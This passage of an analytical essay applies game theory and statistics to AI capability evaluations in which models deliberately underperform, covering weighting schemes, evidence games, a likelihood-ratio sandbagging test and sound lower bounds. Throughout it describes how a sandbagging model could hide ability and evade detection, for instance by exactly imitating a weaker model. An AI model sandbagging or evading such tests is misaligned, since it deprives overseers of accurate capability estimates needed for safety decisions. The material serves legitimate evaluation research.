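where bⱼ is the weight on that test and δⱼ is the model's ability to distort it. The honest scores ηⱼ are themselves imperfect indicators of capability.

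If nobody can commit to weights in advance, the weights must be the best fit to the scores the model produces in response to them. This is the fixed point again, and Ball proves that exactly one set of linear weights satisfies it. The proof assumes that the ability to distort scores is unrelated to capability, which may be wrong for AI, since stronger reasoners seem to sandbag more readily.

Many evaluators would pool their tests with the kind of hierarchical model described earlier, which fits abilities and test difficulties together. Suppose they add a bias term for sandbagging and refit the model as new systems arrive. In the linear case, if the refitting converges, it converges to Ball's fixed point. The bias term serves as β₀ and removes the average shading. If the statistical model also estimates how much the shading varies on each test, it will give less weight to the tests where it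 varies most. But it treats that variation as fixed, when part of it is a response to the weights, so it still gives the scores more weight than a committed evaluator would.

Ball also considers an intermediary who can commit to a formula and passes on only the pooled score. In AI testing, this might be an outside laboratory that gives a regulator a single index. A regulator who saw the separate scores would want to reweight them, and models would predict this, but a regulator who sees only the index can't reweight anything. The intermediary can therefore put less weight on the tests where models differ most in their ability to distort, which discourages shading on those tests. It puts more weight on other tests so that the index is right on average.

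Ball's main example has two equally accurate tests, and the ability to distort varies twice as much on the second. Solving his equations for this case gives the following.

| Arrangement | Weight on test 1 | Weight on test 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to honest scores | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| No commitment (repeated refitting) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Commitment to a pooled score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
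| Commitment to the final estimate | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Shading raises the loss substantially above the 0.333 it would be if every model were honest, and commitment reverses very little of that increase. An evaluator with limited resources would probably gain more from looking for a test that is harder to distort than from perfecting the weights on these two.

### A field experiment in Kenya

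Björkegren and colleagues tested rules of this kind on people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as texts sent and battery charging. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

In control weeks, participants got the same reward however they used their phones, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. This showed how much participants changed each behaviour when paid to, and how much this varied between people. In the framework above, the control weeks measured η and the paid weeks measured m and γ.

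The researchers then fitted two kinds of rule to predict traits such as income and intelligence. One used LASSO, a standard form of regression that assumes people will keep behaving as they did in the training data. For the other, they chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to the rule, which makes it a committed estimator with many scores. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they were high earners. Some were told only this, while others also saw the exact formula and sliders that showed how each behaviour would change their payment.

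The robust rules differ from the standard ones much as the theory suggests. In the income rules in the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, LASSO deducts about 0.50 shillings for each text sent, while the robust rule deducts only 0.10. The payment for each outgoing call changes less, from 0.66 under LASSO to 0.53 under the robust rule. Calls were harder to shift than texts, with an estimated cost about 14 times as high.

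Publishing the formula worsened the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). Anticipating manipulation therefore reduced the decline by 59%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 96%. The estimates have also changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) put the two declines at 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) put them at 17% and 6%. In every version, the robust rules' performance declined much less than the standard rules'.

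This is good evidence that a published rule can stay useful when its designers have measured how people respond, though it takes a lot of measurement. The control weeks worked because participants had no reason to hide anything. A model may distort its performance whenever it suspects a test, including one meant only to measure how it behaves when nothing is at stake. It might also work out that its current behaviour will determine the weights used later. Password-locked models avoid this problem, but researchers train in the strength of their response, so it may be a poor guide to other models.

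Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of this field, that the theory generally assumes the decision-maker knows what the subjects value and what they give up by manipulating. For AI models, those are the hardest numbers to get.

### When a lower weight doesn't help

The case for underweighting depends on models differing in how readily they shade. If γ is the same for all of them, the constant removes all the shading, the fixed-point weight is 1 and the estimates are exact. Economists call an equilibrium like this fully separating, because each capability leads to a different score and the evaluator can read one from the other. It arises more generally when weaker models find low scores cheaper to produce and models differ in no other relevant way. Refitting then already gives perfect estimates, so commitment has nothing to add. (It is also worthless in some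 settings where a model can hide ability but not fake it.)

Full separation can fail at the bottom of the scale, where models of different capability may all score zero. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple example that when scores bunch at a limit like this, flattening the rule helps again, even though γ doesn't vary.

If more capable models shade their scores more, the scores bunch together, and the evaluator may need a weight above 1 to spread them out again. This corresponds to a negative correlation in Frankel and Kartik's formulas, where manipulation runs in the opposite direction. For example, if the correlation between capability and shading is 0.8 and the standard deviation of shading at full weight is a fifth of that of capability, the fixed-point weight is about 1.20 and the committed weight about 1.14. The committed weight is still lower than the fixed-point weight, but an evaluator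 who took "put less weight on the score" to mean a weight below 1 would make the estimate worse.

Commitment can also matter far more in this case. Frankel and Kartik describe a limit in which capability and shading are almost perfectly correlated. If the evaluator commits to a weight of 2, shading hides about half of every difference in capability. Doubling the score restores the differences, so the evaluator would know capability almost exactly. An evaluator who kept refitting could at best settle at the only fixed point, near 4, where shading hides almost all of the difference and the test is nearly useless.

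The advice can reverse if the evaluator also wants to measure γ. Frankel and Kartik's example is a college that values the skill of preparing for tests as well as underlying ability. With m = 1 and no correlation, the college should weight scores more heavily than the fixed point once that skill makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to predict. Likewise, when a lot depends on AI models' scores, the scores reveal more about which models are prone to shade and less about capability, so a single test can't be ideal for measuring both.

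The most serious limitation for safety testing is probably that its decisions often depend on thresholds. Podimata distinguishes subjects who value every improvement in their result from those who only care which side of a threshold they fall on. The formula s = mβγ describes the first group. For the second, suppose a model faces restrictions when βx + β₀ exceeds 70, which is equivalent to a cutoff on x. If the evaluator halves β and adjusts β₀ to keep that cutoff in place, the model would shade just as much as before. Commitment may still help, since Ball cites several papers in which the best policy is to announce a cutoff and refuse to move it after seeing the scores. But the evaluator then has to choose where to put the cutoff, and the weight on the score no longer matters.

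## What can be learned from a model that can hide ability but not fake it?

A model can hide its ability to write a working exploit by handing in broken code, but it can't fake that ability. A working exploit is what economists call hard evidence, which a player can withhold but can't fabricate. Most of their work on it assumes that a player loses nothing by withholding, whereas Frankel and Kartik assume that the player loses something. This difference matters a lot for whether commitment helps.

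### Proof of strength but not of weakness

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, explain the asymmetry with a pianist. Someone who can play the piano can perform a sonata or bang on the keys at random, while someone who can't play can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the performer can play, but banging could come from either person. Similarly, a model that solves a problem must be capable enough to solve it, but a model that fails could have any level of ability.

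A correct answer proves only that the model produced it, and the model may have guessed or memorised it. A longer test can rule out guessing, since a model that guesses on 50 four-option questions has practically no chance of getting 40 right. To rule out memorisation, the evaluator needs new problems.

If everyone wanted to look good, hard evidence would be enough to reveal the truth. Suppose job applicants are worth 80, 50 or 30 to an employer, in equal numbers, and all of them can prove their value. The employer pays what they expect an applicant to be worth. If nobody offered proof, everyone would get the average, about 53, so the best applicants would prove they are worth 80. The employer would then expect a silent applicant to be worth 40, so those worth 50 would offer proof too, leaving only those worth 30 silent. Economists call this unravelling. Ben-Porath and colleagues credit the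 argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who showed in 1981 that it holds in every equilibrium of a game like this one.

A sandbagging model wants a low estimate, so a model with a capability of 30 would gain by proving that it can't do better. It has no way to prove this, because a stronger model could produce all the same failures. The stronger model could prove its ability but prefers not to, so unravelling never starts.

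Assuming the worst doesn't help either. An employer can assume that a silent applicant is worth as little as the evidence allows, because better applicants can prove otherwise. But an evaluator who assumes that every low scorer is as strong as the evidence allows will overrate the weak models, which have no way to prove that they are weak.

### What a low score is worth

Suppose that a quarter of models can score 80 and the rest only 30, that they all want low estimates, and that strong models can imitate weak ones for free. Every model then scores 30. If the evaluator wants the smallest average squared error, the best estimate is the average capability of the models with that score:

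0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 30 = 42.5.

This is also the average capability of all models before testing, so the evaluator has learned nothing from the test. The typical error is 21.7 points. It would be 25 if the evaluator treated the scores as accurate and 43 if they assumed the worst.

Adding more levels of capability doesn't change this. If every model can imitate all weaker ones without penalty, a stronger model never has to receive a higher estimate than a weaker one. Of all the estimation rules with that property, the most accurate gives every model the same estimate, which is the overall average capability.

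Elicitation helps because it takes away the model's choice. Suppose that better prompts, tools or training make 80% of the strong models show what they can do. Those models score 80. The strong models that still hide are 5% of the total and the weak ones are 75%, so the best estimate after a score of 30 is

(0.05 × 80 + 0.75 × 30) / 0.80 ≈ 33.1.

| Share of strong models exposed | Best estimate after a score of 30 | Share of low scorers that are strong | Typical error over all models (points) |
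|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.5 | 25% | 21.7 |
| 50% | 37.1 | 14% | 16.4 |
| 80% | 33.1 | 6% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 30.8 | 2% | 5.5 |

A failure is therefore much better evidence of weakness after a serious attempt at elicitation. But the evaluator can't infer the exposure rate from the scores. If they assume it is 80% when it is really 40%, the low scorers have an average capability of 38.3, and the estimate of 33.1 is about 5 points too low. Experiments on models trained to sandbag can give only a rough idea of the rate. And if a capability of 80 is dangerous, a 6% chance of it may matter more than whether the average is 33 or 38.

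### Can the evaluator do better with a promise?

An evaluator might try an amnesty, promising lenient treatment to any model that shows its ability. Let a be the estimate promised for a score of 80 and b the estimate promised for a score of 30. Strong models will show their ability only if a is no higher than b, but the evaluator would like a to be 80 and b to be 30. Whenever a is below b, raising a or lowering b makes the estimates more accurate, so the best promise sets both to the same value, which is again 42.5. Promising 40 for a high score and 43 for a low one would get every strong model to reveal itself, but the typical error would rise to 23.

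Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, prove a general version of this. They compare an evaluator who commits to a rule in advance with one who sees the evidence and then responds as they like, and find that both get the same outcome. The theorem is about "truth-leaning" equilibria, in which a player who is indifferent shows all their evidence and the evaluator takes unexpected evidence at face value. It has the following conditions:

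- Showing or withholding evidence costs nothing.
- Every type of player wants the same thing, such as the lowest possible estimate.
- The evaluator's expected payoff has a single peak. Whatever they believe, there is one best estimate, and moving further from it in either direction is always worse.
- Each type can show everything it has, and imitation carries over: if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.
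- The evaluator gives a definite estimate, not a lottery over several.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) reaches a similar result for problems that can involve several players, such as a dean deciding which department gets a new post. It also assumes that players can show all their evidence. Different types may have opposite preferences, as long as they are indifferent between the same outcomes, so some models could want to look strong and others weak. Each player's private information must be independent of the others', which is doubtful for models from the same developer. The principal can't pay the players, and the principal's payoff must have a particular form, which covers squared error.

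In this class of problems commitment has no value, and neither does randomising the outcome. With squared error it is easy to see why randomising doesn't help. Tossing a coin between estimates of 30 and 55 gives the same average as 42.5 but adds 156 to the squared error. (Choosing the tasks at random is a different matter.)

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the result by looking at players whom the principal can't tell apart, which in the example above are the models that score 30. A weak model among them would benefit from a lower estimate, and the evaluator would like to give it one, but the model has no evidence to offer. A strong model has the evidence but would need a reward for showing it, and the evaluator wants that evidence only to raise the model's estimate.

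### Do capability tests meet the conditions?

A strong model sometimes fails at a task it is trying to do, and a weak one sometimes succeeds by luck. The standard theory leaves out this noise by assuming that a player's type fully determines what they can show. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies players who choose among random signals, for example by picking a referee whose exact words they can't predict. In general, the best procedure then takes several rounds of communication, and the principal may have to randomise what they ask for. A long test on which every model has a stable success rate comes close to the noiseless case, but a handful of attempts at a very hard task does not.

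The condition on imitation can fail too. Suppose a monitor catches any drop of more than 30 points. A model with a capability of 80 can pass for a 50, and a 50 can pass for a 20, but an 80 can't pass for a 20. Hart and colleagues give an example where imitation doesn't carry over and there are two truth-leaning equilibria. One has an average squared error of 0.67, the same as the best committed rule, and the other has 2.67. Commitment could still be useful there, but only to ensure the better equilibrium. A test may also be too short for a model to show everything it can do, like an audition where a pianist who plays both classical music and blues has time for only one piece.

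Squared error satisfies the single-peak condition, and so do many payoffs that penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) gives an example where the condition fails and commitment helps the principal. An agent has a number from 1 to 1,000 and wants the principal's guess to be as high as possible. The agent can prove its number unless it is 1,000, which is twice as likely as each of the others. The principal gains only if the guess is exactly right. Without commitment, the principal guesses 1,000 whenever an agent offers no proof, so no agent offers any, and the guess is right 2 times in 1,001. If the principal commits to guessing 0 when there is no proof, every agent that can prove its number does so, and the guess is right 999 times in 1,001.

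Under squared error, the same promise makes the principal's estimates worse. Agents with 62 or more prove their numbers anyway, and the principal's best guess for the rest is about 61.76, which gives an average squared error of about 1,835. Guessing 0 instead raises that error to about 1,998, because the guess is off by 1,000 whenever the agent's number is 1,000. Even with the exact-guess payoff, the promise works only if agents can prove nothing except their own number. A sandbagger that can imitate every weaker model would pick a lower score.

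Safety decisions are often about whether to restrict a model. Lipman shows that commitment adds nothing to two-way decisions like this either, though truth-leaning may no longer select an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives the example of a regulator who approves an aircraft design only if at least two-thirds sure that it is good. Half of designs are good, and two-thirds of the makers of bad designs have damaging test results, which they can hide. In every equilibrium, they hide the results often enough that the regulator rejects every design. A maker with damaging results then has nothing to lose by disclosing them. But if all makers with damaging results disclosed them, the regulator would be 75% sure of the remaining designs and would approve them, so these makers would start hiding their results again.

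The theorems also take the mix of types as given, as Preusser notes about earlier work on accept-or-reject decisions. This is a strong assumption for AI, because developers who know the rule may build different models in response.

### Models that want different things

The condition on preferences may be the least realistic one. A model might want to look weak enough to avoid restrictions but capable enough to be deployed. Suppose that half of models have a capability of 40 and want the lowest possible estimate, and the other half have a capability of 70 and want an estimate close to 50. (This reverses a salary example by Hart and colleagues.) Without commitment, the stronger models imitate the weaker ones, so every model gets an estimate of 55, which is off by 15.

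Now suppose the evaluator commits to estimating 65 after a high score and 35 after a low one. Both estimates are 15 points from what a strong model wants, so it has no reason to hide its ability, and every estimate is off by only 5 points. The commitment must be binding, because once the scores are in, the evaluator would rather report 70 and 40, and a strong model that expected this would score 40.

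Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that commitment can help even if all types rank the outcomes in the same order. In terms of restrictions on AI models, one version of the example looks like this, with 40% of models weak and the rest strong:

| Restrictions | Value to a weak model | Value to a strong model | Evaluator's payoff if the model is weak | Evaluator's payoff if it is strong |
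|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Light | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

All models prefer lighter restrictions. On a scale where heavy restrictions are worth 0 and light ones 1, a strong model values moderate restrictions at 0.7 and a weak one values them at 0.5. If the evaluator can't commit to a policy in advance, the strong models hide their ability, and the evaluator does best by imposing moderate restrictions on everyone, for an average payoff of 1.54. If it can commit, it can promise moderate restrictions to any model that proves its strength and give the others a lottery, with a 30% chance of heavy restrictions and a 70% chance of light ones. A strong model also values the lottery at 0.7, so it has no reason to hide, and the evaluator's average payoff rises to 1.58.

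The gain is small and fragile. If the chance of heavy restrictions is 29%, the strong models hide and the payoff falls to about 1.40. If it is above a third, the lottery restricts weak models too much to be worth using. Hancart connects the sudden drop in payoff to the value of commitment. For games where the agent has finitely many strategies, Hancart proves that commitment adds nothing if the evaluator's payoff changes continuously with the rule near the best rule. Here the payoff jumps, because a tiny change in the lottery makes every strong model switch to hiding.

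### When hiding has a price

This doesn't contradict the case for commitment in Frankel and Kartik's framework, because hiding ability carries a penalty there. The example with capabilities of 80 and 30 shows how such a penalty changes the result. Suppose that imitating a weak model is as bad for a strong one as 20 extra points on its estimate, perhaps because the test looks like real work that the model wants to do well. Strong models will then answer honestly as long as the estimate for a high score is at most 20 points above the estimate for a low one.

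| Price of hiding (points) | Committed estimates for scores of 80 and 30 | Typical error with commitment (points) | Typical error without commitment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 and 42.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 46.3 and 41.3 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 57.5 and 37.5 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| 40 | 72.5 and 32.5 | 4.3 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 80 and 30 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on the score is the gap between the two estimates, divided by 50. It is 0 when there is no penalty for hiding, 0.4 when the penalty is 20, and 1 when the penalty is high enough to make every model honest without commitment. Commitment is very useful between the two ends of the table but makes no difference at either end.

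Ben-Porath and colleagues (2019) explain why the two kinds of problem differ. In ordinary mechanism design, a rule separates types by what they are willing to trade. Here, a weak model loses nothing by scoring 30, but a strong one loses 20 points, so a modest gap between the estimates is enough to make strong models honest. Once they are honest, though, the evaluator knows that every high scorer has a capability of 80 and wants to report 80, so the promise has to be binding. When models lose nothing by hiding ability and all types have the same preferences, only evidence can separate them, and an evaluator can use evidence just as well without a promise.

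The evaluator doesn't have to know the exact penalty for hiding ability. If they commit to 57.5 and 37.5 and the penalty is actually 15, every strong model hides its ability and the typical error is 22.2, only slightly worse than without commitment. The penalty probably depends heavily on the kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's success at hiding deliberate errors on multiple-choice questions suggests a penalty near zero there. It may be higher for programming, where some models planned to sandbag but still produced working code, though they may have just been bad at failing on purpose.

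## Can a test be built on a prediction of how a model will sandbag?

A strong model that is keeping its total score across an evaluation's tasks under a limit may do well on some tasks and badly on others in a pattern that a weak model with the same total wouldn't produce. Dyer and colleagues try to predict that pattern by working out how a perfectly rational sandbagger would behave, and they build a statistical test to recognise it.

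### Staying under a limit

In the bandit problem, a gambler keeps choosing between slot machines with different odds. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a version in which the gambler has to stop when the money runs out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to AI agents and finds that the threat of running out can make them reckless as well as cautious. In its example, an assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one more answer to give. A moderate answer is worth 7 points on average and an extreme one only 4.5, because the extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing 100 points. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, which raises its average payoff to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme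 answer.

Dyer and colleagues replace the floor with a ceiling. An agent takes T tasks in sequence. On each one it picks an action and gets a score for how dangerous its response was. The agent wants to act dangerously, so the score is also its reward. If its running total, h, reaches a threshold, h*, the evaluator withdraws it and it forfeits everything, including the points so far. Otherwise the evaluator releases it, and it acts freely for T' further steps, always choosing its favourite action, which is worth μ₁ per step on average. The agent therefore maximises

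E[(h_T + T'μ₁) × 1(h_T < h*)],

where E is the expected value, h_T is the total after the last task, and the final factor is 1 if the agent stayed below the threshold and 0 if it didn't.

Near the threshold, a high score adds a few points but may cost the agent its whole future. Dyer and colleagues prove that it will then prefer the safest action whenever

β(h + T'μ₁) ≥ ε.

Here β is how much the safest action improves the chance of survival, and ε is the most that any other action could add to the reward. The bracketed term is what the agent stands to lose, so a longer future makes the agent more cautious. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the agent performs as well as it can if its score doesn't affect later deployment, and performs worse the more its score does.

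### The simulation

The simulated agent has 50 tasks and five actions. Each action can lead to any of six outcomes, from totally safe to extremely dangerous, with scores of 0, 10, 20, 50, 70 and 90.

| Action | Average score | Chance of scoring 0 | Chance of scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 78.4 | 1% | 90% |
| a₂ | 54.9 | 10% | 73% |
| a₃ | 53 | 25% | 60% |
| a₄ | 25 | 30% | 25% |
| a₅ | 2.4 | 95% | 3% |

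(The paper's appendix prints one probability for a₃ as 0.05, which has to be 0.5 for the average to come out at 53.)

Suppose the threshold is 200, the agent has 150 points with one task left, and 100 free steps would follow. Choosing a₁ gives the agent a 90% chance of reaching the threshold and an expected payoff of about 800. Choosing a₅ gives it a 3% chance and an expected payoff of about 7,750, so an agent capable of a₁ will choose a₅.

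With a threshold of 1,000 (20T), the optimal agent plays a₁ for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixes in weaker actions. With a threshold of 200 (4T), the agent starts playing a₅ sooner and plays it more consistently.

### Sandbagging as the null hypothesis

The evaluator sees only the scores and has to decide which of two processes produced them. A likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the scores under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. In this case the null hypothesis, H₀, is that the agent is following the optimal sandbagging policy. The alternative, H₁, is that it is honestly weak, which Dyer and colleagues take to mean that it chooses a₅ every time. The evaluator clears the agent if

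P(scores | H₁) / P(scores | H₀) > b,

where b sets how much evidence of honesty the evaluator demands.

Most tests of this kind would make honesty the null hypothesis. Making sandbagging the null instead lets the evaluator fix the chance of clearing a sandbagger, which is probably the error they most want to limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with that error rate clears more honest agents. The choice of null doesn't affect how well the test separates the two hypotheses, but with sandbagging as the null, the error rate holds only for a sandbagger that follows the predicted policy. If honesty were the null, the rate of false accusations would hold for any sandbagging strategy, provided the evaluator had described honest agents correctly.

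Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 score sequences under each hypothesis. At a threshold of 500, or 10T, the test separated them almost perfectly, even when the agent could look forward to 10²⁰⁰ free steps. At 200 it worked reasonably well for T' of 10 or 100 and got worse as T' increased. At 100, or 2T, it was almost useless by the time T' reached 100. (The paper also describes this last case as reasonably good, but its action probabilities rule that out.)

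Those probabilities also explain the pattern. An agent with a very long future puts survival first, and a₅ is always its safest action. It keeps choosing a₅ until it can't reach the threshold even by scoring 90 on every remaining task. Dangerous answers then carry no risk, so it switches to a₁. The switch exposes it, because a single score of 90 at that stage is 75 times as likely from a sandbagger as from an honestly weak agent.

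| Threshold | Last task is risk-free if the total so far is | How often that happens | Largest possible gap between the rates of clearing honest agents and sandbaggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8% | 8 points |
| 200 | 100 or less | 51% | 48 points |
| 500 | 400 or less | over 99% | 99 points |

At a threshold of 500, about nine sandbaggers in ten can safely use a₁ on at least the last three tasks. At a threshold of 100, most can never safely use it, and this is already true when T' is 100. But an evaluator would be unlikely to choose a threshold of 100 here, because it would withdraw about 55% of the weakest possible agents, those that always play a₅ and score 120 on average over 50 tasks.

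A sandbagger's behaviour depends on what it believes the threshold to be. An agent that thinks the threshold is 500 when it is 200 will usually start using a₁ too early, and will either cross the real threshold or leave obvious evidence. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict an evaluation is and how much freedom would follow, though whether secrecy is good policy is a wider question. Secrecy also makes the test harder to build. The evaluator has to calculate H₀ from the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong in either direction, and an agent that overestimates the strictness is harder to detect.

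In April 2026, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* described the method as still empirically untested. The simulations show that the test can detect the policy it was built to detect, which is much easier than detecting a real model that may plan badly or have other goals.

### One more round of reasoning

The agent in this model anticipates the threshold but not the test. Dyer and colleagues concede that an advanced agent may realise that the optimal policy exposes it, and may then sandbag in a more sophisticated way.

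If the evaluator also withdraws any agent that the test doesn't clear, an agent that knows this can choose a₅ on every task, including the risk-free ones at the end. Its scores then have the same distribution that the test assumes for an honest agent, so the test clears it just as often. The scores can even be strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. If the evaluator expects a sandbagging agent to choose a₁ on the last four tasks and sees four zeros, those scores alone favour honesty by about 81 million to one.

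Imitation costs the agent the points it could have scored during the evaluation. These must come to less than h*, since a higher total would have led to withdrawal anyway. Let p be the chance that an agent always choosing a₅ gets through both the threshold and the test, and q the chance that the original sandbagger does. Imitation is certainly worthwhile if

p/q > 1 + h*/(T'μ₁).

With a threshold of 500 and 100 free steps, the right-hand side is 1.06. Even with a single free step it is only 7.4, so a test that let through 90% of honest agents and 10% of sandbaggers would still make imitation the better choice. If the agent knew about the test, almost any test good enough to be useful would lead it to adopt a policy that the test can't detect. The test would still stop the agent from behaving dangerously at the end of the evaluation, but the evaluator would learn nothing about what the agent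 can do.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, shows that an evaluator who observes only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however cleverly they analyse the scores. An inexact imitation may leave traces that a more discerning evaluator could find, but it can still work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the red team's models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the methods that looked only at behaviour, so such imitation is feasible, at least for models trained to do it.

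### Where to stop

Designers of spam filters and fraud detectors have the same problem. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to 2004 work by Dalvi and colleagues, who found the full equilibrium too complex to compute. The 2004 procedure builds the best classifier for honest data, then finds the best attack on it, then builds the best classifier against that attack, and so on. Dyer and colleagues in effect stop after the third step. That is reasonable if the opponent can't see or predict the new classifier, but a model that has read about the method may be able to predict it.

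An evaluator who predicts one step further faces the same problem at the next step. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes the chain as "I think that A thinks that I think…" and suggests stopping when the defender has no more information about the opponent, then representing the rest as uncertainty. An evaluator might, for example, believe that 70% of sandbaggers foresee only the threshold, while 30% also foresee the test and imitate honest agents. If the test catches 95% of the first group and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, it will also catch 5% of the imitators, or 68% of sandbaggers overall. That figure is more realistic than 95%, but the evaluator has no obvious way to estimate the 30%, which would probably rise as the method became better known.

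In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best response to the other's, so neither gains by thinking one step further. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, solve part of this problem for a simpler game. An attacker picks a probability distribution for its data from a permitted set, and some distributions carry a larger penalty than others. A defender sees a fixed number of samples and decides whether they came from the attacker or from an honest user. In equilibrium the attacker may randomise, and the defender can use a likelihood-ratio test against the attacker's whole mix of strategies.

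In one of the paper's examples, each sample is a 0 or a 1. Honest users produce a 1 half the time, and the attacker can choose any rate from 60% to 90%, but would prefer 90% if detection didn't matter. If the attacker chose 90%, the defender's error would shrink by a factor of about e^0.111 with each extra sample. At equilibrium, the attacker moves closer to the honest rate and the factor is only about e^0.032, so the defender needs roughly three and a half times as many samples for the same accuracy.

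The error shrinks towards zero only because Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that the attacker can't copy the honest distribution exactly. In the survival bandit, the attacker can copy it by always choosing a₅. An equilibrium version would therefore need to specify which score patterns a strong model can produce, what the model loses by producing each one (including any effort needed to fail convincingly), the share of models that sandbag, and the relative harm of missing a sandbagger or accusing an honest model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives an efficient way to compute every equilibrium when an attacker has to trade evasion against the effectiveness of its attack, but it assumes that these losses are known. Yasodharan and Loiseau also leave sequential tests, such as evaluations that stop when a running total reaches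 a limit, to future work.

### What honest weakness looks like

So far, an honestly weak agent has been one that always chooses a₅, which is trivial for the strong agent to imitate because a₅ is also one of its own actions. Real models may be harder to copy. A small language model makes particular mistakes on particular questions. To copy it, a larger model would have to know which questions those are, or have a small model to consult. If the larger model copied the mistakes slightly wrong, a test that compared individual answers might still have some power.

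But a more realistic account of weakness could also make the test worse, because honest models don't all fail in the same way. Suppose a weak agent learns from earlier tasks and ends a 500-threshold evaluation with scores of 0, 90, 90 and 90. If the test expects a sandbagger to use a₁ on those four tasks, the scores favour sandbagging by about 4,400 to one, although the agent has hidden nothing. The same would happen if the tasks the agent could do came last by chance.

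An evaluator could protect such agents by letting H₁ cover a range of honest behaviour, including learning, uneven skills and middling ability. Each addition gives a sandbagger another pattern to imitate, and some of these patterns would let it score more points. For example, a strong agent could pose as one that improves late and use a₁ on the last few tasks. The evaluator could narrow the range by running weaker models of known ability through the same tasks, though a new model may be weak in ways that none of those are. Tests that don't require predicting the sandbagger's behaviour avoid part of this difficulty, but they still require a sound description of honest performance.

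## Which tests and bounds stay valid when the model knows them?

A test or bound is sound if its stated error rate holds whatever the model does, even if the model knows the method. It is informative if it narrows the range of capabilities consistent with the evidence. Accusing one model in twenty at random is sound, because no model can change the 5% false-alarm rate, but the evaluator learns nothing from it. The likelihood-ratio test for the survival bandit can be very informative, but it is not sound, because its error rate holds only for a sandbagger that follows the predicted policy.

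Suppose an evaluator wants an upper limit on capability that is correct at least 95% of the time for every model. If a model with a capability of 90 perfectly imitates an honest model with a capability of 30, its limit must still be 90 or above in at least 95% of tests. The honest model produces the same data, so it gets the same limits. A sound upper limit is therefore almost useless against perfect imitation. To get a tighter limit, the evaluator has to make imitation harder or assume a cap on shading, as the interval from x to x + c does.

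Ignoring luck, adding a fixed correction, a, to every score gives a sound upper limit only if a is at least c, whether or not the model knows the correction. An evaluator who sets a to the average shading in past experiments has no guarantee, because the next model may shade by more than that.

### A lower limit from the best score

Lower limits are much easier, because a model can't do better on new questions than its ability allows. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a large pool, and the model answers 60 correctly. A model with a true success rate of 51.3% would have a 5% chance of scoring 60 or more, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the capability is at least 51.3%.

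This limit stays valid even if a strategic model changes its behaviour partway through the test, although the calculation normally assumes a constant success rate. If the model's chance of answering the next question correctly never exceeds θ, whatever has happened so far, it is no more likely to get at least a given number of answers right than a model that always tries its best. A model that knows the formula can make the limit uselessly low, but it can't make it exceed θ more than 5% of the time.

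Evaluators usually try many prompts and tools and report the best result, so the limit must be corrected for the number of attempts. If they try 20 set-ups, the model's true success rate is 50% with each, and the scores are independent, then about 60% of the time at least one score will reach 59, which is enough to put the uncorrected limit above 50%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of attempts. With this correction, a best score of 60 gives a limit of about 45.5% after 20 attempts and about 43% after 100. The correction is valid however closely related the attempts are, provided that the evaluator chose the set-ups in advance or used new questions each time.

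Alternatively, the evaluator can find the best set-up on one set of questions and measure it on another, which needs no correction. A model that expects this may fail the second set, which makes the lower bound on its capability weaker but still valid.

A lower limit on a model's capability can be too high if the model has memorised the answers or the marking is too generous. It also doesn't measure how much more the model could do, so a model with a lower limit of 20% could have a capability of 100%.

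### Medians and trimmed means

Robust averages are designed for data that includes some bad values. If a model could score close to 70 on each of ten tests but deliberately scores 0 on one, the mean falls to about 63. The median stays close to 70, and so does a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores.

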